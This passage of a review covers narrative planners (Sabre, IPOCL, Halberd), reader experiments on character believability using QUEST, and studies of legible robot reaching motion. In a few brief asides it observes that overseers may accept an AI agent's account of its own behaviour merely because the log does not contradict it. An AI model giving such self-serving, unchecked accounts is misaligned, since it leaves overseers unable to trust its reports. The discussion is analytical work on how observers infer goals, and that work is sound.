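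Sabre sets no limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested. To keep the computation finite, it calculates only the beliefs that could affect an action, a trigger, an observation or someone's utility. Unless the author specifies otherwise, characters start with true beliefs and assume that everyone else shares them.

### A search inside a search

Sabre uses the same search procedure for the author and the characters. It begins with the author, the true initial state and an empty plan, then works as follows.

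1. If the plan has raised the utility of the person it is for, and has no unnecessary steps, the search returns it.
2. Otherwise, the planner picks an action whose preconditions hold.
3. For every other character who must consent, it starts a new search within that character's beliefs, looking for a plan that begins with the action and raises the character's utility. If any of these searches fails, it rejects the action.
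4. If they all succeed, it adds the action to the plan and goes back to step 1.

When the author's search reaches Tom's first step, it starts another search within Tom's beliefs. When that search reaches the purchase, it starts a further one within what Tom thinks the merchant will believe. The amount of computation grows quickly, and the search may never end if the problem has no solution, so users set a maximum depth.

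Ware and Siler tested Sabre on problems from seven story domains. They then counted the stories, no longer than Sabre's shortest solutions, that two weakened versions would accept. One version kept motives but made every character omniscient. The other kept beliefs but let characters do anything they thought possible, with or without a motive. In the last two columns below, the first number is how many of these stories Sabre also accepts, and the second is how many it rejects.

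| Story domain | Characters | Possible actions | Time to first solution | Full Sabre | Motives only | Beliefs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 3 | 34 | 1 ms | 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Space | 2 | 32 | 6 ms | 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Hubris | 2 | 14 | 47 ms | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Raiders | 3 | 39 | 1.4 s | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 110 |
| BearBirdJr | 2 | 20 | 14 min | 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 110 |
| Lovers (average of 9 problems) | 3 | 312 | 40.3 min | 10 | 0 / 0 | 3.2 / 50.7 |
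| Tom's story (average of 2 problems) | 4 | 836 | 6.2 h | 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 13 |

Ware and Siler warn that these counts do not prove Sabre better than earlier planners, because it is unfair to judge a planner on problems it was not built to solve. They conclude only that it would not work here to take an ordinary motive-based planner and discard the stories in which characters know too much. The version without beliefs found only one of Sabre's stories in all seven domains.

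The counts also use Sabre's own definition as the standard, so they cannot show whether an audience would agree with it. Ware and Siler rely on an earlier experiment, in which people read a pirate story, for evidence of audience agreement.

### What Sabre leaves out

Sabre's characters are never unsure of anything. In its logic, not believing something is the same as believing the opposite, so the merchant who hasn't seen Tom's coin must believe that Tom has none. Ware and Siler chose this restriction so that Sabre could solve larger problems. Ostari, a planner that represents uncertainty, ran out of memory on the smallest Lovers problem. Ware and Siler acknowledge that some stories, such as murder mysteries, may need uncertainty.

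The restriction also means that characters cannot act to find something out. Sabre can't explain why someone would try a door handle to see whether the door is locked, because a character who is already certain about the door does not expect to learn anything. For the same reason, it couldn't explain why an AI agent would open a test file to find out what a program should do.

Condition 3 leaves another gap because it requires a character to expect a gain. Someone who runs away just to stay alive ends up no better off than before. The author can fix this by making safety raise the character's utility or by lowering the utility first. *Speeding up Narrative Planning with Causal Width Search and Pruning* (Birchmeier and Ware, 2025) describes a test story in which the hero becomes hungry, which lowers his utility and gives him a reason to hunt a deer and eat it.

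People must define every action and trigger, as well as a utility function for each character.

The program generates the 836 possible actions in Tom's story by filling in a small set of templates, such as one character buying an item from another. The story's author still has to foresee what those templates will allow, and Ware and Siler say that errors in them are hard to find.

The characters' believability depends heavily on the utility functions the author writes for them. The merchant is honest only because her utility function gives her nothing if she is a criminal. Without that rule, she would have a motive to rob Tom. Because the author supplies every utility function, Sabre never has to infer what any character wants.

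### Faster and simpler versions

Birchmeier and Ware report that Tom's story now takes an average of about 1.3 seconds to plan when any ending will do and 6.5 seconds when Tom must succeed, even with a simple breadth-first search. The comparison with 6.2 hours is not fair, though, because they limited the length of the story, the length of each explanation and the depth of nested beliefs to the smallest values that allowed the known solutions. Someone writing a new story would have to guess those values.

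Birchmeier and Ware propose discarding unfinished plans that contain too many actions with no use so far. This let every search method they tried solve more problems. But the technique can undervalue actions that only change what someone believes. They imagine a version of the story in which Tom doesn't know where to buy the medicine until he reads an advertisement. He could walk to the market without reading it, so their measure counts the reading as unnecessary, even though it gives him a reason to go.

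*An Answer Set Encoding for Narrative Planning with Theory of Mind* (Siler and Ware, 2025) rebuilds Sabre's model using answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a general-purpose solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. The part that applies to every story has only about 115 rules, so researchers can change the definition of a good story without rewriting a large program. Siler and Ware changed condition 5. Their version removes the action being tested, along with any later actions that become impossible or unexplained without it, and checks whether the character ends up worse off. A plan can therefore explain its first action even if a later step is pointless.

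The solver is generally slower than Sabre. With default settings, it planned a prison-break story in 15.4 seconds, compared with Sabre's 20.3, but it needed about 13.5 hours for a spy story that Sabre planned in under a tenth of a second. With the best settings for each, Sabre was faster on every problem. Five problems, including Tom's story, were too large for the solver.

The new version also lets authors leave parts of the initial state open for the solver to fill in, although the characters are still certain of everything. When Siler and Ware left most or all of the starting locations open in the prison-break story, the solver placed the hero in front of the police with a smuggled weapon, and the story ended after one action.

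### Asking a language model instead

Researchers have also tried to speed up the search with language models. In *Planning Stories Neurally*, Farrell and Ware used one to suggest which events to explore first and found that it helped in most domains. But in *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, Senanayake and Ware (2025) found that the models were rarely more accurate than standard planning heuristics.

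Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier, in *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*, remove the characters' searches altogether. Their planner, Halberd, still searches for a story that satisfies the author. At each point it prompts a language model with a description of the situation, including what the characters want and believe, to pick out which possible actions make sense. The version they later tested on readers examined over 99 per cent fewer states than Sabre but took about 70 per cent longer, because each call to the model was slow. It also failed to solve some problems. If the model rejects an action that the story needs, the planner never explores what would have followed.

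Across four language models, Sabre found explanations for 70 to 85 per cent of the motives that Halberd's stories required. Each language model gives a one-sentence reason for every action it approves, whereas Sabre produces a plan that anyone can check step by step against the rules of the story world.

Senanayake and colleagues then asked people to mark the actions that did not make sense. Readers marked 32 per cent of the actions in Halberd's stories and 21 per cent of those in Sabre's, even though every action in Sabre's stories had passed Sabre's test. Another group chose between pairs of stories and picked Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times. The percentages are rough, because readers agreed about which actions to mark only slightly more often than they would by chance.

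## Reader experiments: what believability ratings measure

Readers who mark the actions that make no sense to them may also be reacting to clumsy sentences or a dull plot. To avoid this, Riedl and Young's *An Objective Character Believability Evaluation Procedure for Multi-Agent Story Generation Systems* did not ask readers about the quality of a story. Each reader saw a "why" question about a character's action, paired with a possible answer, and gave a goodness-of-answer rating for how well the answer fitted. Riedl and Young compared these ratings with the predictions of QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions.

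### How QUEST answers a "why" question

Graesser, Gordon and Brainerd (1992), in *QUEST*, describe a program meant to give the answers that adults typically give. It stores knowledge as a graph of nodes connected by arrows, called arcs. An event node represents a change in the world, such as the death of a dragon, and a goal node represents something a character wants. An intentional action needs one of each, because the character wanted to do it and then did it.

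Four kinds of arc matter most in stories:

- An outcome arc leads from a goal to the event that settles whether the character achieved it.
- A reason arc leads from a goal to a larger goal that it serves.
- An initiate arc leads from an event to a goal that it prompts.
- A consequence arc leads from one event to another that it causes or makes possible.

To answer a "why" question about an action, QUEST starts at the action and follows outcome and initiate arcs backwards and reason arcs forwards. Suppose the question is why Aladdin slew the dragon in the story that IPOCL planned. An outcome arc leads back from the slaying to his goal of slaying the dragon. Reason arcs lead from that goal to his goals of taking the dragon's lamp and giving it to the king, and an initiate arc leads back from there to the king's order to fetch the lamp. QUEST predicts that readers will accept any of these as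 an answer. It predicts that they will reject "because he wanted to kill the genie", because the arcs it follows don't lead to that later goal. It also predicts that answers will seem worse the more arcs separate them from the question, but Riedl and Young didn't include distance in their test.

An IPOCL plan records each character's goals and what prompted them, so a program can turn the plan into a QUEST graph. An ordinary plan records only which actions make others possible, and the graph made from it has no initiate arcs.

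### The Aladdin experiment

Riedl and Young gave IPOCL and an ordinary planner the same characters, actions and required outcome, in which King Jafar marries Jasmine and a genie dies. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin kills a dragon and brings its lamp to the king. The king summons the genie, who casts a spell that makes Jasmine love the king, and Aladdin kills the genie. The story doesn't explain why Aladdin does any of this. IPOCL's story contains the same ten events and three more: the king orders Aladdin to fetch the lamp, the king orders the genie to cast the spell, and the genie frightens Aladdin.

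Thirty-two computer science students each read one of the stories for extra course credit. They then rated question-answer pairs from 1 (very bad answer) to 4 (very good answer). There were 82 pairs for IPOCL's story and 52 for the other. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets to show how much readers differed.

| QUEST's prediction | IPOCL's story | Ordinary planner's story | p-value |
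|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.20 (0.17) | 2.99 (0.46) | Just under 0.0585 |
| Poor answer | 1.19 (0.14) | 1.30 (0.18) | Below 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two stories were equivalent, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The result for good answers misses that threshold. Riedl and Young called it significant in their first report and strongly suggestive in the later one. Both tests counted only differences in IPOCL's favour. Counting differences in either direction would double the p-values, and neither would then be below 0.05.

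The texts differed in other ways. IPOCL's text has five sentences that state what a character wants, such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die", and the other text has none. Riedl and Young attribute these sentences to the program that turned the plans into prose, and expect that the results would be the same without them because people are good at inferring intentions. They did not match the lengths of the stories, though they doubt that padding the shorter one would have mattered. The king also falls in love at the start of IPOCL's story but only near the end of the other, too late to explain his earlier actions. Any of these could account for rating differences of 0.2 and 0.1 on a four-point scale.

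The readers of the ordinary planner's story disagreed much more about the good answers. Riedl and Young looked into this and found that readers tended to accept a motive if nothing in the story counted against it. For example, one question-answer pair explained Aladdin's journey to the mountains by the king's wish to summon the genie. In IPOCL's story, the king has sent him for the lamp. In the ordinary planner's story, Aladdin goes unasked, but a reader who has seen the king use the lamp can still suppose that this was the journey's purpose. Riedl and Young expected some readers to suppose this and others not to.

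Reader experiments suggest that readers keep several explanations in mind until something disproves them. Storytellers can therefore rely on the audience to fill in a missing motive. The same habit can mislead someone overseeing an AI agent, who may find the agent's explanation of its own behaviour convincing merely because nothing in the log contradicts it.

*Question Answering in the Context of Stories Generated by Computers* (Cardona-Rivera, Price and colleagues, 2016) gives better evidence that readers think in something like IPOCL's frames of commitment. The researchers showed 40 viewers a computer-planned film in which Ethan frees Frank from a prison and then steals a crown, and asked them questions to answer in their own words. They combined these answers with some random ones to make 912 question-answer pairs, and 40 new viewers each rated a selection. They then built several QUEST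 graphs from the same plan to see which best predicted the ratings. For "why" questions, a graph that used frames of commitment fitted the ratings far better than one that ignored them. Everyone had watched the same film, so length and wording can't explain the difference.

### Characters who fail or change their minds

IPOCL's characters always succeed, so the Aladdin experiment could not show how readers interpret failure. Sanghrajka and Young, in *Evaluating Reader Comprehension of Plan-Based Stories Containing Failed Actions*, used stories from Headspace, a planner whose characters can attempt actions that turn out to be impossible. In one, Dolores tries to shoot the lock off her cell door, finds the gun empty, loads it and tries again. Readers rated the answers nearest the question in QUEST's graph 3.11 on average, and those farthest away 2.11. One of the nearest answers was that Dolores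 had believed the gun was loaded.

These averages come from only nine people. Sanghrajka and Young discarded another 33 for failing comprehension checks. The checks were question-answer pairs with expected ratings, so they probably favoured people who already answered as QUEST predicts. The story also opens by telling readers that Dolores wants to escape.

Dolores revises her plan but keeps her goal. In *Plan-Based Intention Revision*, Amos-Binks and Young propose using QUEST to test whether readers notice when a character gives up one goal and adopts another. In their model, characters do this only when they come to believe they can't achieve the first goal. Suppose Tom, from the Sabre example, finds that the medicine is gone and decides to buy the sword instead. The proposed test would use three question-answer pairs.

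| Question | Answer | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| What was a consequence of the medicine having gone? | Tom believed that he could not get it | Good |
| Why did Tom want the sword? | Because the medicine had gone | Good |
| Why did Tom want the sword? | Because he wanted the medicine | Poor |

The third pair checks that readers see a new goal and not another step towards the old one. An overseer needs to make the same distinction when an agent meets an obstacle and starts doing something unexpected. But readers who supply motives freely may spoil the check. They could easily suppose that Tom means to use the sword to take the medicine from whoever bought it, and so rate the third answer highly. Amos-Binks and Young describe the test but report no results from readers.

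### Choosing a plan for a pirate

Ware and Siler support Sabre by citing the pirate experiment from *Combining Intentionality and Belief*. In that paper, Shirvani, Farrell and Ware asked whether people prefer plans that fit both the characters' motives and the planner's beliefs about what is possible.

In their story, Blackbeard has buried treasure on Skull Island. James has a map but no ship, Marley has a ship, and both want the treasure. The researchers generated every sequence of up to seven actions that ends with Marley having it, and divided each sequence into a story so far and Marley's plan for the rest. They then sorted the plans by two tests:

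- **Motive:** every action serves a goal of each character responsible for it. Marley fails this test if she plans to steal James's map after he has dug up the treasure, because the map is no use to her by then.
- **Belief:** Marley thinks the plan is possible. If Blackbeard has moved the treasure to Port Royal without her knowledge, a plan to sail there and steal it fails this test, even though it would succeed.

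Online participants read the story so far, then saw two plans drawn at random from different sets and chose the one that made more sense for Marley to be considering. After excluding people who failed comprehension questions, Shirvani and colleagues had 60 choices for each comparison.

| Preferred plans | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | All other plans | 0.011 |
| Pass the belief test | Plans that fail it | 0.024 |
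| Pass the motive test | Plans that fail it | 0.059 |
| Pass the motive test | Plans that fail both | 0.046 |
| Pass both tests | Plans that pass exactly one | 0.085 |

Participants showed no significant preference between the motive set and the belief set. They also showed no significant preference for plans that passed only one test, whichever it was, over plans that failed both.

The results are in the direction the researchers predicted, but they are weak. Shirvani and colleagues do not report how many people chose each plan. If people chose at random, they would pick a given set in at least 37 of 60 choices about 4.6 per cent of the time, so even a modest preference can produce a p-value near 0.05. A strict correction for the five comparisons in the table would lower the threshold to 0.01, which none of them meets. The preference for motivated plans over plans that fail both tests is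 also hard to attribute to motive alone, because 3,532 of the 4,920 plans that passed the motive test also passed the belief test.

### A fishing contest against a cheat

In the same paper's second experiment, participants played a text game against a computer-controlled crook. Each tried to finish with more fish than the other, and could see the other's actions only when they were in the same place. Either could secretly swap the bags when handing them in. Participants read in the instructions that the crook would swap them if he thought it would help him win, and that he did not expect the player to do so. So the crook might catch nothing and wait for the player to fill a bag that he could take.

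Shirvani and colleagues recruited 100 players and discarded the data of 18 who had misunderstood the rules. After the game, the remaining 82 saw a list of everything the crook had done, and 72 of them said that his actions made sense. So large a majority is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the players already knew the crook's goal and that he was willing to cheat, and they judged his actions with the full list in front of them.

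Fewer players had anticipated what the crook did. The researchers designed the game so that nobody could win without anticipating something he did, and only 28 players won. Another 11 lost but thought the crook had more or fewer fish than they had seen him take, so they had presumably allowed for something out of sight. A further 24 identified unseen actions only when the researchers gave them a list of possibilities. Shirvani and colleagues count all three groups when they report that 63 of 82 players showed some anticipation. Without the players who needed the list, the total is 39, just under half.

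Almost nine in ten players found the crook's behaviour sensible in hindsight, while about a third anticipated it well enough to win. Some of the losers may have predicted him correctly but played badly, so the win rate may understate how many players predicted him. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a player who calls an opponent's behaviour sensible may not have been able to predict it.

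### Fitting a known goal and finding a hidden one

Most participants in these experiments knew the goal before they judged the behaviour. They read in IPOCL's text that Aladdin wanted the genie dead, saw Marley's goal beside her picture in the pirate experiment, or knew in the fishing game that the crook wanted to win. These participants judged how well the actions fit a given goal, which is P(actions | goal) in Baker and colleagues' formula, but an overseer needs to know how likely a goal is given the actions, or P(goal | actions). Readers who knew whether the maid meant to steal the letter or plant a forged one would find her believable either way, but that would not help an observer who didn't know which goal she had.

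Goodness-of-answer ratings have another weakness as a test of inference, because a reader can give full marks to two answers that can't both be true. The low ratings for poor answers also don't show that readers can tell plausible goals apart. Riedl and Young formed their question-answer pairs by combining the goals already in each story, which produces answers such as killing the dragon in order to kill the genie. Rejecting these answers is much easier than choosing between two goals that would each explain why Aladdin went to the mountains.

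The researchers could fairly reply that storytellers usually want the audience to know what characters want, and that the experiments test whether the characters behave accordingly. Judging how well actions fit a goal is also part of inferring the goal from those actions, and a planner that predicts people's judgements could supply the estimates of fit that Bayes' rule requires.

Readers can also work out what a story leaves unsaid. In the experiment that accompanied their *Treasure Island* model, Shirvani and colleagues asked readers what characters believed, and what they believed about one another's beliefs. The model matched the readers' agreed answer on 95 per cent of 62 questions, compared with 40 per cent for a model in which every character is omniscient and 54 per cent for one with a single layer of individual beliefs.

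This reply is right that inference depends on fit, but applying Bayes' rule also requires knowing how well rival goals fit, and the experiments tested only goals that were in the story. Beliefs are also easier to recover than goals. A reader who knows which characters saw an event can usually work out who believes it happened, but two characters who have seen the same things may want different outcomes. Even the belief questions were difficult, since 195 of the 255 responses were unusable because participants had misunderstood the opening situation or the story.

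### A study that would test inference

Researchers could test whether readers can infer a character's goal by reusing Marley and not telling readers what she wants. She would want the treasure for herself in one version, want James to have it in another, and want to hand James over to Blackbeard in a third. All three would begin with the pair sailing to Skull Island and James digging up the treasure. Marley would then steal it, take James home with it, or call Blackbeard. An ordinary planner could supply a fourth version with the same opening, in which she has no goal.

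The texts would be equally long and never mention what Marley wants. The researchers would also have to set her goal before planning began, so the planner could not add a motive to an action it had already chosen.

One group of readers would pause at set points and write down what they thought Marley was trying to do. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues collected free answers for a similar purpose. Ware and Young, in *Validating a Plan-Based Model of Narrative Conflict*, compared their planner's model of conflict with the conflicts that readers reported. Free answers would show which goals occur to people without prompting and supply plausible wrong answers for the next group.

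The second group would pause at the same places and divide 100 points among the suggested goals, "something else" and "no particular goal". The researchers could turn the points into probabilities and use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. They would take the difference between the reader's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), square each difference, and add up the squares. A lower score is better.

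Before the three versions with goals diverge, a reader who divides the points equally among those goals scores 0.67, whichever goal is correct. A reader who puts every point on the treasure scores 0 in one version and 2 in each of the others, an average of 1.33. The score therefore penalizes premature confidence, which a goodness-of-answer rating does not.

A third group would give ordinary goodness-of-answer ratings at the same moments in the story. If they rated "because she wanted the treasure" close to 4 when the second group gave that goal only a third of the points, high ratings would be poor evidence that readers had found the right goal. If the ratings instead dropped whenever a rival goal fitted equally well, the Aladdin experiment would deserve more weight as a test of inference.

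## A reaching robot: motion that shows its goal early

Roboticists have tested whether observers can infer a goal from an action, which most of the reader experiments did not. Dragan and Srinivasa showed people videos of a hand reaching for one of two objects and asked them to stop the video as soon as they knew which one. An early correct answer scored more than a late one, and a wrong answer scored nothing.

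A person clearing a table beside a robot needs to know early which object it is reaching for, so that she can start on the plate while the robot is still reaching for the empty bottle. Industrial robots usually work alone, so their planners search only for a motion that reaches the goal without hitting anything.

### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legibility therefore depends on inferring the goal from the action, and predictability on inferring the action from the goal, which are Csibra and Gergely's two directions of inference.

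A robot that moves as people expect makes its intentions clear when only one goal could explain the motion. Many roboticists had assumed this was always so, but if two bottles stand close together, a straight reach for the right-hand bottle looks much like a reach for the left-hand one for most of the way. If the hand swings out to the right, its path is less expected, but an observer can rule out the left-hand bottle sooner.

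Handwriting shows the same conflict. People usually scrawl in a diary, but write more carefully for other readers. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might still struggle to read it.

### From cost to probability

To turn these definitions into numbers, Dragan and Srinivasa use a cost function C, which assigns a number to every path. It represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, whether or not the robot's own planner does so. The simplest example is path length, for an observer who expects the hand to go straight to its target. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and any path ξ (the Greek letter xi) has the score

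predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

The score lies between 0 and 1, and each extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7.

The model of goal inference is a form of inverse planning. The observer treats costly paths as possible but exponentially less likely than cheap ones. For each goal, the observer considers all the paths that lead there and asks what share of their total probability belongs to paths that begin with the motion seen so far. Adding up every path is too slow for an arm with many joints, so Dragan and Srinivasa let the cheapest path stand in for all the others. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, this gives

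P(G | motion from S to Q) ∝ exp(−C[S→Q] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)) × P(G)

Here C[S→Q] is the cost of the motion so far, V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal G, and P(G) is the prior. The numerator reflects the total cost if the hand takes the lowest-cost path to the goal from its present position, Q. The denominator reflects the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start, S. A goal therefore loses probability when the motion so far is an inefficient way to reach it.

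The legibility score is an average of the probability that the observer gives to the actual goal G*, taken over the whole motion:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | motion up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end.

### Two paths to the same goal

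Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and could be reaching for an object at (−1, 4) or one at (1, 4). The observer considers both equally likely and uses path length as the cost. The length of the path so far is the same whichever goal the hand is heading for, and both goals are equally far from the start. These terms cancel, which leaves

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_right − d_left))

where d_right and d_left are the straight-line distances from the hand to the two goals.

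On the straight path to the right-hand goal, the hand passes through (0.25, 1), which is 3.09 units from that goal and 3.25 from the other, so the probability of the correct goal is about 0.54. A bent path could go to (1, 1) first and then straight up. At (1, 1) the distances are 3 and 3.61, and the probability is about 0.65. The bent path is 4.41 units long, about 7 per cent longer than the straight path, which is 4.12.

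The next table shows both paths to the end, assuming the hand rises one unit per second. The weights come from f(t) = T − t.

| Height of the hand | Weight | P(right), straight path | P(right), bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The weighted average over these five moments is 0.56 for the straight path and 0.61 for the bent one, so the bent path is more legible, but its predictability score is about a quarter lower.

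Both columns end at 0.88 because the hand could still travel two more units to the other object, though a real observer who saw the fingers close would be certain. The probabilities also depend on the size of the scene. If every distance were doubled, the straight path's 0.54 would become 0.58. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that a robot has to exaggerate more when it reaches for something close.

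### How the optimiser bends the path

A score can rank two paths, but a robot also needs a way to find a good one. The method of Dragan and Srinivasa starts with the most predictable path, stored as a series of points, and improves it in small steps:

ξᵢ₊₁ = ξᵢ + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇legibility[ξᵢ]

The gradient, ∇legibility, is the direction in which to move each point to raise the score fastest. The number η controls the step size, and the matrix M⁻¹ spreads each point's movement to its neighbours so that the path stays smooth. These calculations use squared speed as the cost, which also favours straight paths. With this cost, the formula for goal probabilities is quick to compute and more accurate than it would be with path length.

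With two possible goals, the robot's path bulges away from the wrong one, and the bulge grows as the goals move closer together. Animators call this exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, but nobody had programmed it into the robot. If the robot is reaching for the middle object of three, the most legible path is the predictable one, because leaning either way would suggest a neighbouring object.

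Legible motion also differs from cautious motion. In a scene with an obstacle, the optimiser moved the robot's path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because this separated it from the path to the wrong goal.

Designers have to tell the optimiser which goal to make clear. If they enter the wrong object, it will produce a path that points observers towards that object, so a legible path is good evidence of the robot's goal only if the designers are honest.

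### A small effect, and a robot that people misjudged

For their first study, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor whose head was out of the frame. In every video, the character reached for the same one of two nearby objects, along a path that scored higher for either predictability or legibility.

Different people judged legibility and predictability. Those judging legibility stopped the video when they knew the goal. The legible paths scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, since the choice of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The advantage was weakest for the human actor. People who watched the actor's legible reach were usually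 right but took longer to answer, perhaps because people lose confidence when a human moves even slightly oddly.

Participants judging predictability were told the goal and drew the path they expected. They then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched that path. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, again a small effect. The result was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human actor as a success, but their printed p-value of 0.28 would not support this and may be a misprint.

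For HERB the prediction failed. People found its legible path at least as close to their expectations as its predictable one. To find out why, the researchers asked five new people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers:

- HERB's hand is so big that it would come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- HERB would also come in from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person.
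- HERB is too stiff to reach naturally and would move one joint at a time, along two straight lines.
- HERB would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- HERB would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

All five expected the robot to act sensibly, but they disagreed about what was sensible for a robot with that body. The formalism assumes that the designer knows the observer's cost function, and here no single function would have fitted everyone. HERB's legible path still helped people identify the goal, so a rough cost function can be useful, but it predicts poorly whether a particular observer will be surprised.

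Experience with the robot may help people expect its predictable motion. Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes a further test in which 16 people first watched HERB make a predictable reach to a different place. About 70 per cent then chose the predictable path as the better match for their expectations. The thesis gives a p-value of 0.025, which is hard to reproduce. If each person made one choice, at least 11 of the 16 would pick the predictable path by chance about one time in ten.

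### Why unlimited exaggeration confuses people

In the two-goal example, the right-hand goal becomes more probable the further right the hand swings. A detour through (3, 1) makes the path 64 per cent longer and raises the probability at that point to 0.80. A detour through (10, 1) makes the path nearly five times as long and raises it to 0.87. But if the hand went that far past both objects, few people watching would be 87 per cent sure that it was reaching for one of them.

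The error comes from the terms that cancelled earlier. The cost of the motion so far is the same for both goals, so it has no effect on the comparison. Under the model, someone who wants the right-hand object is about five million times less likely to take the detour through (10, 1) than to reach straight for it. For someone who wants the left-hand object, the detour is about 34 million times less likely than a straight reach. The model therefore favors the right-hand goal, even though the detour is very unlikely under either goal. An observer who could also consider that the robot was broken, or after something else, would probably prefer one of those explanations.

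Squared speed has the same problem. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a scene with two goals the optimiser can always improve the score by moving the path further from the wrong goal, however unpredictable the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had already proposed a remedy, which they call a trust region. The optimiser may raise the legibility score only while the path satisfies

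C[ξ] ≤ β

Here β is the highest cost the designer allows, and is unrelated to the β in Baker and colleagues' model. Once the path's cost reaches β, the optimiser can change the path's shape only in ways that don't raise the cost.

The limit keeps the path within the range where the model is reliable, but does not change the model. As Dragan acknowledges, the limit only approximates an observer who includes "something else" among the possible goals, and the designer still has to find the right β through tests with people.

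### Finding the limit

In their second study, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven paths for the dot. One was the predictable path, labelled β = 0, and the others were the most legible paths with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people and kept the results of 297. Each person watched one 28-second video and stopped it when they knew the goal.

The choice of path now accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, ten times as much as in the first study. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The average score was highest at β = 40. The researchers had expected it to fall at higher values, but it did not fall significantly.

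The individual scores suggested that this was because hardly anyone stopped the video in the middle when the detours were largest. People either stopped it almost at once or waited until near the end, when the dot was close to its goal, so the scores could not show whether the middle of the motion was confusing.

The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a path with β at 0, 40 or 320. They asked which goal the dot was heading for, how confident people were in their answer, and how strongly they believed it was heading for neither goal. People were most accurate and most confident at 40. Their belief that the dot was heading for neither goal was much stronger at 320 than at 40.

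The first test missed this confusion because observers could choose when to answer and had only two options. The study of Marley's goals proposed earlier would avoid both problems.

### Making tea with HERB

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and Forlizzi, 2015) reports that legible motion also led to smoother teamwork than predictable motion when people worked beside the robot instead of only watching videos. Dragan describes how HERB fetched coloured cups for tea orders and 18 participants collected the ingredients from bins of matching colours. They could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

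Each participant worked with predictable, legible and functional motion, all of which took the same time. Functional motion came from a planner that explores movements at random until it finds one that reaches the goal without a collision. The important test was the third order, for which two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot.

On that order, participants identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The type of motion made no difference on the first order, where the cups were far enough apart for a predictable reach to be clear. Twelve participants preferred the legible motion overall.

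Participants lost some of the time they saved by identifying the cup early. Fifteen participants finished the third order sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some of them identified the cup early but then hesitated while gathering the ingredients, looking back at the arm to check that they were right.

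Functional motion did worst, but the comparison exaggerates its faults because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and deliberately used the one with the lowest legibility score. Participants saw deliberation in these paths. One wrote that "the robot appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", and another that it seemed to have a mind of its own. But the robot had its target before the arm moved, and the wandering came from the random search.

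Participants also did not clearly separate legibility from predictability in their ratings, although the formalism depends on that distinction. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, though the difference was not significant, and their ratings of the two properties were strongly correlated (0.91). Some wrongly said that the predictable reach had first headed for the wrong cup. Dragan suggests that once people had understood a motion easily, they saw it as natural and direct. As in the fishing contest, a judgement made afterwards is a poor measure of what people expected beforehand.

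### When a straight reach is clearer

Other researchers have found that a curved path doesn't always help. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues sat 30 people in front of a real Baxter robot with a row of ten cups within its reach. As the arm moved, each person turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was heading for. Each person saw 150 reaches of five kinds.

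People settled on the correct cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at its target. They were next fastest when the hand pointed at the target but moved in an exaggerated curve. The difference was not significant in any of the researchers' tests, so the study is better evidence that the curve didn't help than that it did harm. The direction of the hand had a clearer effect, as people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup when the hand moved in a straight line but pointed down at the table.

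Zhao and colleagues suggest that curves confuse people when there are many targets, and the formula for goal probabilities supports this. Suppose the earlier example had a third object at (3, 4), with all three equally likely at the start. At (0.25, 1) on the straight path, the correct goal would have a probability of 0.36. At (1, 1) on the bent path, it would have a probability of 0.35, and the new object would be the most likely goal at 0.46. An optimiser given all three objects could take this into account, but Zhao and colleagues used a ready-made curve based on the idea of exaggeration. *Through the Clutter* notes that most earlier work tested legible motion only in uncluttered scenes, and reports that a planner designed for crowded scenes improved legibility on Baxter robots.

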